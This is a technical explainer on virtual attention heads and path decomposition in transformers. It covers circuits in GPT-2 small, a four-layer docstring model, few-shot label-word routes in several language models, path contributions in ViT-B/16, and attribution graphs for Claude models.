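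Merullo and colleagues found the score too noisy to use on whole matrices. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This can happen when two heads interact through only one pair of components. Suppose each head has 64 equally strong components that overlap only by chance, except for one pair with a cosine of 0.8. That pair alone scores 0.8, but it raises the whole-matrix score only from 0.036 to about 0.038.

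The results for individual components were much clearer. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, two of the 64 in the duplicate-token head 3.0, matched the S-inhibition heads far better than the rest. Component 7.9.6 of head 7.9 was among those that read them. The strong part of this virtual head therefore has at most two dimensions on the sending side, and only one for each receiving component.

The output of the S-inhibition heads was just as narrow. In head 8.6, for example, one of the 64 components matched the query-key matrix of name-mover head 9.9 far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average.

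To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the best-matched component of one S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although removing the one in 7.3 had little effect. When they instead kept only the best-matched component of each of the four heads, 4 components out of 256, the average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so almost half of it remained. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head left just 0.04, so the strongest components are not the ones that carry this signal.

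Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a vector along one component's output direction made head 9.9 avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the vector's sign and length. The effect was the same whichever name was the right answer. The replacement vector carried no information from the prompt, so the direction itself must encode which of the two positions to avoid. Random heads and other components did not have this effect.

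Intervening on a few directions can mislead, because the intervention may work by activating a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the signals in these directions between nearly identical prompts. Using directions found from the weights alone, the swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed the answer in 35% of cases, close to the 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task. A baseline from earlier work gave −8% and 0%.

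These edits all change the S-inhibition heads' output. The evidence for the value edge from head 3.0 is less direct. Merullo and colleagues found that adding vectors from the two-dimensional duplicate channel to the residual stream just before the S-inhibition heads could also change which name head 9.9 attended to less. But they added the vectors at "Mary" or the first "John", not at the second "John", where head 3.0 normally writes the duplicate signal. Vectors in the residual stream can also affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, not just their values. The experiment therefore shows that later heads respond to the channel, but it does not isolate the virtual head.

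It is also unclear how this channel supplies a position. On long sequences of random tokens, the two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. But a signal that only marked the second "John" as a repeat would be the same whichever name came first, so it could not give the S-inhibition heads the position to avoid. Either the channel carries more information than this mark, or the position comes from other heads, such as the induction heads.

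The value edge may not be unique to GPT-2. In Pythia-160m, Merullo and colleagues found one S-inhibition head, 6.6, which also acts mainly through a single component. An induction head, 4.11, matches that component strongly through values, but they did not test this connection by intervention.

### Why a search of the weights can miss it

Yamagiwa and colleagues compare whole subspaces, and their measure does not detect this chain. Only one of their strongest value pairs links heads with known roles. It runs from head 10.0 to head 11.3, and neither is a duplicate-token, induction or S-inhibition head.

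They also ranked all 9,504 pairs by score and checked how well the ranking picked out the 36 heads they had assigned to known classes. A random order would score about 0.25, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Their measure scored 0.446 for queries and 0.451 for keys, but only 0.289 for values.

The narrow channel may be one reason for the weak result on values. The measure adds up the squared cosines of all 64 angles between two subspaces, so it ranges from 0 to 64, and unrelated heads score about 5.3. A channel two dimensions wide can add only about 2. Two older similarity measures did better on values, at 0.409 and 0.428, so part of the weakness comes from the measure, not the value connections.

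The value pairs that do score highly often end in head 4.7, which Yamagiwa and colleagues identify as an identity head, where each position attends almost entirely to itself. Its attention pattern is therefore close to the identity matrix, so the product A2·A1 is close to A1. Such a pair is algebraically a virtual head, but only the first head moves information between tokens, and head 4.7 then transforms it in place.

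### A virtual head in the strict sense?

In their path patching of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed but let the MLP layers recompute, so the measured effect of one head on another includes every route through the MLP layers between them. The results therefore do not show that the information passes unchanged from one head to the next. Four MLP layers lie between heads 3.0 and 7.9, eight between heads 0.1 and 8.10, and only one between head 6.9 and the S-inhibition heads of layer 7.

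MLP layers matter for the task as a whole. Removing the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single MLP layer has little effect, but removing all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Head 0.1 writes just before the first MLP layer, so its output is especially likely to change before it reaches the S-inhibition heads.

The component analysis suggests that head 3.0 connects directly to head 7.9. The two outlying components of 3.0 write directions that component 7.9.6 reads, and this match depends only on the two heads' weights. There would be no obvious reason for the match if the signal depended entirely on an MLP layer to translate it. So 3.0 and 7.9 probably form a virtual head in the strict sense. The share of the effect that takes this direct route is unknown, but researchers could measure it by repeating the path patching with the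 MLP outputs frozen as well.

### An output that changes where another head looks

These virtual heads affect the output mostly through the queries of the name-mover heads. The frozen-pattern ablation of Elhage and colleagues would miss this effect, because the name movers would still attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The ablation would make the name movers alone appear responsible for the answer, although they need the chain to attend to the right name. Wang and colleagues could detect the chain's effect because they recomputed the later heads' attention patterns in the final run.

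The problem does not arise in Adhikari's toy model, whose second layer is also its last.

### Two previous-token heads in a docstring circuit

The doubt about MLP layers does not apply to a circuit for completing Python docstrings, because it occurs in a four-layer attention-only model, pretrained on ordinary text and Python code. Docstrings are the descriptions that programmers put at the start of a function. A function might have the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and its docstring describes them one per line, each introduced by the word "param". After the line about "size", the model should predict "files" following the next "param".

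The model can solve this by finding "size" in the function's definition and then taking the next argument. To do so, it must represent that "files" comes after "size", although a comma separates them. Head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files". Both act here as previous-token heads, although their attention spreads over the last few tokens. This trained model therefore chains two previous-token heads, as in the constructed example.

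At the last "param", head 1.4 also acts as an induction head and fetches "size" from the docstring line above. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then attend to the argument that carries the same information, which is "files", and copy it to the output.

The researchers who found the circuit located these steps by activation patching, replacing activations in a normal run with those from an altered prompt. Their first altered prompt had random words in place of the arguments before "files" in the definition. Before layer 1, the information that mattered was at "size". Before layer 2, it was mostly at the comma, and before layer 3 it was at "files". Only head 1.4 wrote it to the comma in layer 1, and only head 2.0 wrote it to "files" in layer 2.

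This method replaces a head's whole output rather than only what it sends to one chosen input, so the edge from 1.4 into the values of 2.0 is an inference. The inference is well supported because head 2.0 attends strongly to the comma and what it writes at "files" depends on "size", even though the comma's own embedding contains no information about "size". Layer normalisation is the only nonlinear operation that can act on the information between the two heads, so if the inference is right, they form a virtual head in the strict sense.

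The virtual head's output then enters the keys of heads 3.0 and 3.6 and helps determine which argument they attend to. Freezing the attention patterns would therefore hide its effect here too.

The circuit is also consistent with the idea that virtual heads can replace heads that look two tokens back in deeper models. The two-layer TransformerLens model uses a single head to look back two tokens, while this four-layer model uses a chain of heads, at least for this task. One circuit cannot show how often this happens.

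The eight heads in the proposed circuit do not account for all of the model's accuracy. For their main tests, the researchers added extra argument names to the definition so that the model could not succeed just by counting lines. The full model then chose the right argument 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. With only the eight heads working normally, it was right 42% of the time. Adding three more heads raised this to 58%.

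One of the eight heads, 0.5, may also be part of the chain. It writes at "size" before head 1.4 reads from that position, and patching its output changes the logit difference by up to 1.1. But forcing it to attend only to its own position reduces the difference by less than 0.1, so it mostly transforms each token's embedding in place. If head 1.4 reads that output through its values, then 0.5, 1.4 and 2.0 form a virtual head of order 3, although the information moves between tokens only twice.

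## Information moved in two steps in few-shot prompts

Unlike the docstring model, most language models have MLP layers, which may change information between one head and the next. Few-shot prompts show how hard it is to tell whether this happens. A few-shot prompt contains a few input-output pairs followed by a new input. After the pairs "Moldova, Chisinau" and "Georgia, Tbilisi", the model should continue "Germany" with "Berlin". It has to infer from the pairs that the task is to name capitals, and it needs this information at the last token, where it predicts the answer.

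### Label words as collecting points

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that information from the examples reaches the last token in two steps. They studied text classification, where each example is a text followed by a label, such as a film review followed by "Positive". They suggested that each label word gathers information from the text before it in early layers, and that the last token collects this information from the label words in later layers.

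To test the first step, they stopped the label words from attending to any earlier word in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Blocking the first five layers had a large effect on the models' answers. Blocking the last five layers, or blocking randomly chosen other words instead of the label words, had almost no effect. The answers therefore depend on information that the label words receive from earlier text in the early layers. The test can't show which part of the earlier text matters, because it blocks attention to the formatting and the other examples as well as to the text each label belongs to.

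In another experiment, the researchers kept only the vectors computed at the label words and at formatting such as "Review:", and discarded everything else in the examples. Accuracy fell from 56.8% to 55.6% in GPT-J and from 51.9% to 45.0% in GPT2-XL. When the models were given the same words as plain text, without the vectors computed in context, accuracy was 40.8% in GPT-J and 38.8% in GPT2-XL. So these vectors contain much of the information the models use from the examples.

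However, the formatting includes the colon just before each label. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, that in Llama 3 and Falcon models this colon represents the input text better than the label word does. They describe a longer route, in which information moves from the text to the colon, then to the label word, and then to the last token.

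Cutting connections in Llama 3 8B gave mixed support for this route. With four examples, the model was right 68.6% of the time. Cutting the connections from colons to label words lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and cutting those from label words to the last token lowered it by 10.2, while cutting equally many random connections lowered it by at most 0.2. But without any examples, accuracy was 17.9 points lower, so some of the examples' benefit must bypass the label words. One bypass Cho and colleagues identified runs from colon to colon.

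### Cutting connections in Gemma-2 2B

Blocking a connection can show that a model uses it, but not that it is enough for the model to do the task. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of connections that would preserve the performance of Google's Gemma-2 2B on five tasks.

The researchers cut the connection from position A to position B by replacing the keys and values that B reads at A, in every head and layer at once. The replacements came from a prompt with random words in place of all inputs and outputs. Other positions still read the original keys and values at A. The separators between words stayed the same, so B could still detect the prompt's format.

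The simplest circuit they tested keeps the connections from each example's input to its output, from each output to the last token, and from the new input to the last token. This is the two-step route, with the outputs in the place of the label words. For most tasks they then added connections between examples. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

| Task | Example | Full model | Simplest circuit | Chosen circuit |
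|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | pseudoscarus → pseudoscarus | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Present-Past | give → gave | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Person-Sport | Kasey Keller → soccer | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Country-Capital | Malaysia → Kuala Lumpur | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalization | mousse → Mousse | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The chosen circuits keep at least 90% of the full model's accuracy, and the same circuits do so in the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2. Each accuracy comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The drops to 0.41 and 0.55, however, are far too large to be due to chance.

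These results support the two-step account and extend it beyond classification. They also change it, because inputs and outputs pick up information from earlier examples in the lower layers, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization. The last token collects the results mainly in the middle and upper layers. An input also passes information directly to its output, with little need for the separator between them. Cho and colleagues used a different prompt format, which may explain why they found that this information went through the separator.

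The connections between examples matter more when some examples are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so that pair fits both the copying task and the past-tense task. When seven of the ten pairs were ambiguous like this, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the simplest circuit's accuracy fell from 93% to 56%. In a larger circuit with 90% accuracy, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the last token reads at the three unambiguous examples with activations from a prompt with no ambiguous pairs, and accuracy dropped to 46%. The outputs of the unambiguous examples must therefore normally carry information about the ambiguous ones around them.

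Some of these routes take more than two moves. In the Country-Capital task, information about one country can pass to the next country in the prompt, then to that country's capital, and then to the last token. If nothing nonlinear acted on the information along the way, this route would be a virtual head of order 3.

Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that a related three-stage circuit works before a model is accurate. Inserting activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

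### Does the second move use values or keys?

The second move forms a virtual head only if the gathered information travels in its values, not if it acts through the keys.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the two in Qwen3-4B. Their prompts pair sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments. They changed the prompt in one of two ways, by replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class or by exchanging the two labels throughout. They then took only the keys or only the values at the label words from the changed prompt and inserted them into the original run. For the eight heads that read the labels most selectively, the right label's lead over the other changed as follows, in nats:

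| Change to the prompt | Keys inserted | Values inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| Labels exchanged | +0.56 | −2.16 |

Information about the sentence's class must first move to the label word, where it affects the later heads' keys. The label's identity is already present at the label word, so it moves only once, through the values. On this task, the information that moves in two steps therefore mostly determines which label the later heads copy, as in an induction head.

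Wang, Li and colleagues found results consistent with this. In late layers, the last token's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with a score near 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. GPT2-XL also tended to confuse labels whose words had similar keys.

By contrast, when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys that the last token reads at the example outputs with keys from other examples of the same task, accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the queries had no clear effect either. This rules out the explanation that the last token succeeds by attending to the examples most similar to the new input. They also conclude that the task information travels only through the values, which goes a little too far, because the replacement keys came from the same task and could still have identified it.

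The difference may come from whether the prompt contains the answer. In classification, the prompt already contains the right label, so a model can answer by choosing which label to copy. When asked for the capital of Germany, which is not in the prompt, the model has to collect a description of the task and apply it to a new country. The best candidates for virtual heads are therefore in tasks like those Bakalova and colleagues studied.

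### What an MLP layer could add between the moves

Even when the information travels through values, the heads form a virtual head only to the extent that the information stays in the residual stream, unchanged by the MLP layers at the intermediate token. Bakalova and colleagues left the MLP layers running and did not study what they do, but one of their results suggests that something nonlinear happens there.

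They replaced what the last token reads at the example outputs, this time with activations from prompts containing other pairs. Correct pairs from the same task left accuracy intact. Mismatched pairs, such as France with London, made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Person-Sport, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy as long as the inputs were still athletes and the outputs still sports.

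A virtual head alone would have trouble distinguishing correct from mismatched pairs. With fixed attention patterns, the two-head chain adds a vector that depends only on an example's input, and the second head on its own adds one that depends only on its output. If the last token attends equally to both examples, "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" produce the same total as "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". An MLP layer at the output token could compare the two words before the second head moves the result to the last token.

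This argument is only suggestive, because an attention pattern that depends on whether the words match could also make the comparison. A simple sum can also sometimes reveal a mismatch when the mismatched outputs come from outside the prompt, as they did in the experiment. In the copying task, for instance, two identical words could cancel, while two different words would leave a remainder.

Other studies also point to processing between the moves. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations. They found that in Gemma-1 2B, the features that detect a task influence the features that carry it out, and that this influence passes through both attention and MLP layers. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao added a signal for the sentence's class to the label words.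 Splitting the signal across four layers helped the right answer by 0.56 nats, while adding the same total in one layer helped by 0.37. They take this as a sign that each layer reads and reshapes what earlier layers wrote.

### A test that would separate the two

The share that belongs to virtual heads can be measured by changing only what the early heads contribute directly to the late heads' values. Let m be the output token of an example and t the last token. A late head's value input at m is the residual stream there. Let h be the part of it that one early head wrote. If the normalisation factors stay fixed and are folded into the weights, subtracting h from this input changes the late head's output at t by

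−A2tm · W_OV2 · h, where h = Σs A1ms · W_OV1 · x_s

and x_s is the residual stream at source position s when the early head reads it. This is exactly the virtual head's contribution through m, with the sign reversed. The test would then take four steps:

1. Run the model on a few-shot prompt. Record all attention patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation factors, and what the early heads write at the example outputs.
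2. Run it again with the patterns, MLP outputs and normalisation factors held at their recorded values. Subtract the early heads' contribution from the value inputs of the late heads, and from nothing else.
3. After the last of the late heads, let the model compute normally and record how far the right answer's logit falls.
4. For comparison, remove the early heads' outputs from the residual stream at the example outputs and let the MLP layers there respond. Pass only the resulting values to the late heads, and again record the fall.

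If the logit fell by 1 in the strict test and by 4 in the comparison, two-head chains would account for about a quarter of the effect. Some of the rest could come from longer virtual heads, if another head transforms the information at the same token. Repeating the comparison with the MLP outputs fixed would include those longer chains but exclude the MLP layers. In Gemma-2, the normalisation that follows each attention layer has to be fixed too.

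It would be better to replace the early heads' contribution with what the same heads write when the examples contain random words, because this keeps the contribution's average in place. If the direct route and the MLP route are each sufficient alone, removing either one will change little. The reverse test, which starts from the prompt with random words and restores only the early heads' direct contribution, would detect this redundancy.

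None of the few-shot studies described here ran this test. When they cut connections between positions, the MLP layers at the intermediate tokens still processed whatever reached them. Adhikari removed the first layer's output from a later head's values, but the toy model used had no MLP layers to hold fixed.

Gao and Gao came closest to measuring what the MLP layers do to the information at the label words between the two moves, but their measurements concern the last token after the second move. In Qwen3-4B, they replaced the outputs of twenty label-reading heads at the last token with those from a prompt with one sentence of the other class. With rare words as labels, this reduced the right answer's lead by 1.08 nats. The reduction was 0.81 nats when they held the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers fixed, and 0.39 when they also fixed the inputs of the MLP layers there,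 so about 40% of the effect passed through late MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding these inputs fixed did not reduce the effect at all.

The circuits in Gemma-2 2B are a practical place to start. Bakalova and colleagues have already identified heads that collect information from the example outputs, including 12.1, 14.0 and 14.1, which do so in all five tasks. One of their patching runs with three examples took about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. Person-Sport is the most promising task for finding a strict virtual head, because the last token seems to need only the types of input and output, and a simple sum can carry both.

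## What pairs of heads contribute in an image classifier

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's output among all the paths that lead to it, whereas most of the experiments so far remove a head, a layer or a connection and measure what changes. The paper uses this method to measure the contribution of every pair of heads in two chosen layers of an image classifier. The measure covers more than virtual heads, but it can show how far the pairs cancel one another. The loss-based ablation of a two-layer model could not show this because it gave only a net figure.

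### Dividing a change in output among paths

The method explains the difference between two outputs, one for the actual input x and one for a baseline input x′, such as a blank image. The input moves from x′ to x along a straight line, and α measures how far it has come, from 0 to 1. At each point, multiply the derivatives along a path: how strongly the input affects the first unit on the path, how strongly that unit affects the next, and so on to the output. The path's contribution is the integral of this product along the line:

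C = ∫₀¹ (∂z_L/∂z_(L−1)) · … · (∂z_1/∂z_0) · (x_0 − x′_0) dα

Here z_0 is one number in the input, which moves from x′_0 to x_0. The units on the path are z_1 to z_(L−1), and z_L is the output.

The contributions of all paths add up exactly to the change in output, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change at any point on the line is the sum of these products over all paths, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating that rate along the line gives the total change. Completeness also holds for groups of paths, as long as every path belongs to exactly one group.

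A toy network from the same paper has two inputs, a and b, and a hidden unit c that holds their product. The output is d = a + b − c. When both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the direct paths from a and b contribute 1 each. On the path from a through c, the gradient is −b, which goes from 0 to −1, so the path contributes the average, −0.5. The path from b through c also contributes −0.5. The four contributions sum to 1, which equals the change in the output.

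The gradient at the end of the line would not have shown this. When a and b are both 1, a small change in either one leaves d the same, so neither input would get any credit.

Patching gives another answer, in which the four effects sum to 0 instead of 1. Resetting a to 0 on the path through c removes the whole product, and so does resetting b, so each of these paths has an effect of −1. Path contributions avoid this double counting by splitting the product between the two paths. Every attention head contains a product like this, because it multiplies its pattern by its values.

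Much of this predates the work of Liu and colleagues. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) divides an output among the input features by integrating gradients along a line, and *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses the chain rule to divide it among hidden units. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measures whole routes through a language model in essentially the same way. Liu and colleagues add the guarantee that the contributions sum correctly at every level of detail, so cancellation can be compared between levels.

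### Four kinds of path through two blocks

The image classifier is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches and treats each patch as a token. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image, and classifies the image using only that token's final vector. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, the model has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer. It has no causal mask.

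Liu and colleagues chose two blocks at a time. In each block, a path either goes through one of the 12 heads or bypasses them all in the residual stream. This divides the paths into four kinds:

| Earlier block | Later block | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Head | 144 |
| Head | Residual stream | 12 |
| Residual stream | Head | 12 |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 1 |

To select one combination, the method stops the gradients through all the alternatives in the two chosen blocks. Gradients can still flow through the other ten blocks by any route.

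The experiment used 50 validation images from each of four ImageNet classes: pill bottle, mailbag, tape player and convertible. The output was the logit of the image's own class, and the baseline was the average ImageNet image.

They approximated the integral with 512 steps. Averaged over each class's images, the contributions differed from the true change in output by 0.2% for pill bottles, 0.05% for mailbags, 0.1% for tape players and 1.1% for convertibles. With 128 steps, the error for pill bottles was 1.8%. Even an error of 1.1% is negligible for the largest kinds of path, but it could matter for a sum close to zero.

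### Most of the output bypasses at least one of the two blocks

For pill bottles and blocks 3 and 9, the largest contributions came from paths that went through a head in one block and the residual stream in the other. Pairs of heads made comparatively small contributions, some positive and some negative.

Three other pairs of blocks, again for pill bottles, divided the output differently:

| Blocks | Largest part of the output | Paths with positive and negative parts of similar size |
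|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Head in block 5 only | Head in both blocks |
| 5 and 10 | Head in block 5 only | Head in both blocks; head in block 10 only |
| 1 and 10 | No head in either block | Head in block 10 only |

Liu and colleagues give the sizes of these parts only in charts. For blocks 1 and 5, the output divided the same way for the other three classes as for pill bottles. Most of it came from paths that bypassed the heads of block 1, whether or not they went through a head in block 5. Paths through a head in each block contributed little on net because their positive and negative parts nearly cancelled.

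By completeness, the contributions of all paths through a head in block 5 add up to the same total, whichever other block the table pairs with block 5. Paths through heads in both blocks contribute little for blocks 1 and 5 and for blocks 5 and 10, so paths through a head in block 5 but not in the other block must contribute nearly the same amount in both cases. These two results are therefore largely the same finding, that block 5 matters a great deal for pill bottles.

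The small head-head part for blocks 1 and 10 means only that little of the output, on balance, depends on paths with a head in both blocks. Attention still matters, because the class token starts out the same for every image, so a path that bypassed the heads in all 12 blocks would contribute exactly zero. The paths that carry nearly the whole output must therefore go through at least one head in the ten remaining blocks, and many may go through several.

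The four pairs of blocks include 576 pairs of heads, about 6% of the 9,504 in a model of this shape. The closest two blocks were four apart, so if heads compose mainly with heads in the next block or two, these measurements would miss it.

Lu and colleagues also found that the residual stream played a large role in BERT models that judged grammar and sentiment. For each word, they searched for the route with the most influence on the answer. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on these routes, so the routes went through a head in only about a quarter of the layers, which would be about three heads in a 12-layer model. Their search was greedy, choosing one node at a time, so it may have missed stronger routes.

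### Changes of sign between images

For each image, the head-head contributions form a table of 144 numbers. Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find patterns in how these numbers vary together across the 50 images of a class. Each pattern has positive weights for some pairs and negative weights for others, and each image gets a coefficient that measures how strongly it shows the pattern.

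In every class, the coefficients changed sign from one image to another. The paper describes this as patterns of heads that change in size and flip sign. At blocks 1 and 5, the largest entries of both the average table and the main pattern were much the same in all four classes. For pill bottles, the main pattern differed between the three pairs of blocks.

The changes of sign do not by themselves show that a pair of heads switches between supporting and opposing a class. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so the coefficients average zero and some have to be negative. If a pair contributes between 4 and 6 on every image, with an average of 5, its deviation from the average runs from −1 to +1, although the pair always supports the right class. Evidence of a switch would have to come from the pair's contribution on each image before the average is subtracted.

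Liu and colleagues treat the patterns only as a sign that coordinated positive and negative contributions are common. They do not identify what any pair of heads detects or moves.

### What a small net sum can hide

Individual pairs can make small or large contributions even when the net sum is small. A sum of 1.44 can come from 144 pairs that contribute +0.01 each, or from 72 pairs that contribute +1 each and 72 that contribute −0.98 each. In the second case, reversing the sign of one negative contribution would more than double the sum. The positive and negative totals, which are 72 and −70.56 in the second case, distinguish the two cases.

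Liu and colleagues therefore measured more than the net contribution. At blocks 1 and 5, the small sum comes from larger positive and negative contributions that cancel. But the positive and negative totals are also incomplete, because they averaged each pair's contribution over the 50 images before adding up the positive and negative averages. A pair that contributed +1 to half the images and −1 to the rest would count as zero.

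Contributions can also cancel within a single pair of heads. Counting only attention, each pair's contribution is the sum of about 138 billion routes through the other ten blocks. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues divided each neuron's contribution first among its 128 connections to the next layer and then among 16,384 paths. The finer division roughly tripled the ratio of the gross total to the net total. The amount of cancellation therefore depends on how finely one divides the model, so it has no single correct value.

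Some of the cancellation may not affect the classification. A pair that raises all 1,000 class logits by the same amount contributes to the right class's logit but leaves every probability unchanged. If another pair lowers them all by that amount, the two contributions cancel, though neither changes the probabilities. Measuring the right class's logit relative to the average logit would remove such contributions.

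Cancellation is common in other networks too. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured single channels in ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention. In the early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this correlation weakened in later layers. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that cancellation can make a gradient-based search of a language model miss important components. Two of the missed components had direct effects on the output 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, because their effects through later layers largely offset the direct ones.

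### Wider than a virtual head

A head-head contribution in this method differs from the contribution of a virtual head because the gradients run through the attention patterns as well as the values. It therefore mixes value composition with query and key composition. The gradients also run through the normalisation steps, the MLP layers and the heads of the other blocks.

Liu and colleagues do not say explicitly that the gradients include the attention patterns, but completeness requires it. If the patterns stayed frozen while the image changed from the baseline to the actual one, the contributions would omit every change in the output caused by shifts in attention, and adding integration steps would not close that gap. The error for pill bottles fell from 1.8% to 0.2% as the number of steps rose, which is consistent with gradients that include the patterns.

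The difference can be large. Suppose that a later head gives a share s of its attention to a token with value v, both single numbers for simplicity, so that its output is s·v. When an earlier head's output changes, the product rule gives

change in s·v = s·(change in v) + v·(change in s)

The term with the change in v is value composition, and the term with the change in s is query or key composition. If the earlier head raises s from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves v at 1, the later head's output rises by 0.6. The method attributes this 0.6 to the pair, but the virtual head contributes nothing, because the later head's value does not depend on the earlier head. In induction heads, too, an earlier head changes where a later head attends, so this method would count their effect as a head-head contribution, whereas the order-by-order ablation counts them as single heads.

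Even the value part would not exactly equal the virtual head's term. Suppose instead that v rises evenly from 0 to 1 while s rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The output rises from 0 to 0.8, and the method assigns 0.5 of that to the change in v and 0.3 to the change in s. A virtual head uses the final attention pattern throughout, so its term would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

A pair's total contribution includes more than the effect of its virtual head, but it can still be smaller than that effect because its parts can cancel. If the value part is +5 and the query and key part is −5, the total is zero although the virtual head may be strong. The small head-head sums in ViT-B/16 therefore set no upper limit on the effects of its virtual heads.

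The method could separate these parts, because completeness allows any finer division of the paths. It would treat a later head's values and attention pattern as separate units, and keep only the paths that enter through the values and bypass every MLP layer and head between the two chosen heads. This would isolate the strict two-head route, although its attention patterns would still vary along the line.

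Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured a similarly narrow route in the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They traced each MLP neuron's output through one later attention head and then directly to the encoder's output, using only recorded attention patterns and OV matrices. When, for all neurons in layer 9, they replaced these contributions with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet was 29.6%. When they replaced the same neurons' activations, which affects all routes, and let later layers respond, the measured effect was smaller, with accuracy at 52.3%, because other components partly made up for the loss.

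The same calculation with an earlier head in place of the neuron would give a virtual head's direct contribution. For an image encoder that reads its output at the class token, it would be

Σj (A2·A1)cj · P · W_OV2·W_OV1 · x_j

where c is the class token, x_j is the vector that the earlier head reads at token j, and P is the matrix that produces the output. As in language models, the normalisation factors would have to stay fixed. In ViT-B/16, this would take one normal run per image and no baseline, and one could compare the result for each of the 144 pairs with its head-head contribution.

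## Chains of heads inside the feature graphs of Claude models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to show how a model arrives at its next token on a single prompt. Anthropic's graphs for its Claude models separate what passes through attention heads from what passes through MLP layers, but they give only the total for all the chains of heads between two points.

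### Features as nodes, linear effects as edges

Most nodes are features, which here are learned directions that are each active on few tokens and often have a meaning a person can name. These features come from transcoders, which are trained to replace MLP layers. A transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and approximates the layer's output as a sum of a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku.

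When the best of these transcoders replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add each layer's approximation error back as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, and its only nonlinearities are in the features.

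An edge is the linear effect of one node on another, equal to the source node's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to the input that determines how active it is.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In the graph, features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which promote the answer. The Michael Jordan features also have a direct edge to the answer. This edge skips all the features in between, so only attention heads can carry it from the name to the last word. The graph doesn't show whether it is carried by one head or a chain of several.

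### Every chain of heads in one number

Path expansion shows what such an edge contains. Suppose a source feature at position i has activation a and writes along the direction d, and a target feature at a later position k reads along the direction e. If two attention layers lie between them, and the normalisation factors are folded into the weights, the edge is

a · eᵀ · [ Σ A1ki · W_OV1 + Σ A2ki · W_OV2 + ΣΣ (A2·A1)ki · W_OV2·W_OV1 ] · d

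The double sum contains the virtual heads. Every term includes at least one head because the two features are at different positions. With more layers between the features, the edge also includes longer chains of heads.

Ameisen and colleagues confirm this in their derivation, where they write an edge as a sum over all paths. Each step of a path either stays in the residual stream or multiplies by one head's attention weight and OV matrix.

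In an invented example, an edge runs from token 1 to token 3, with a source activation of 2. One head attends from token 3 to token 1 with a weight of 0.5, and its OV matrix passes on 0.4 of the signal, so it contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A chain of two heads goes through token 2, with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Their OV matrices together pass on 0.5 of the signal, so the chain contributes 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. The graph shows the edge with a weight of 0.8, which would be the same if either route carried all of it.

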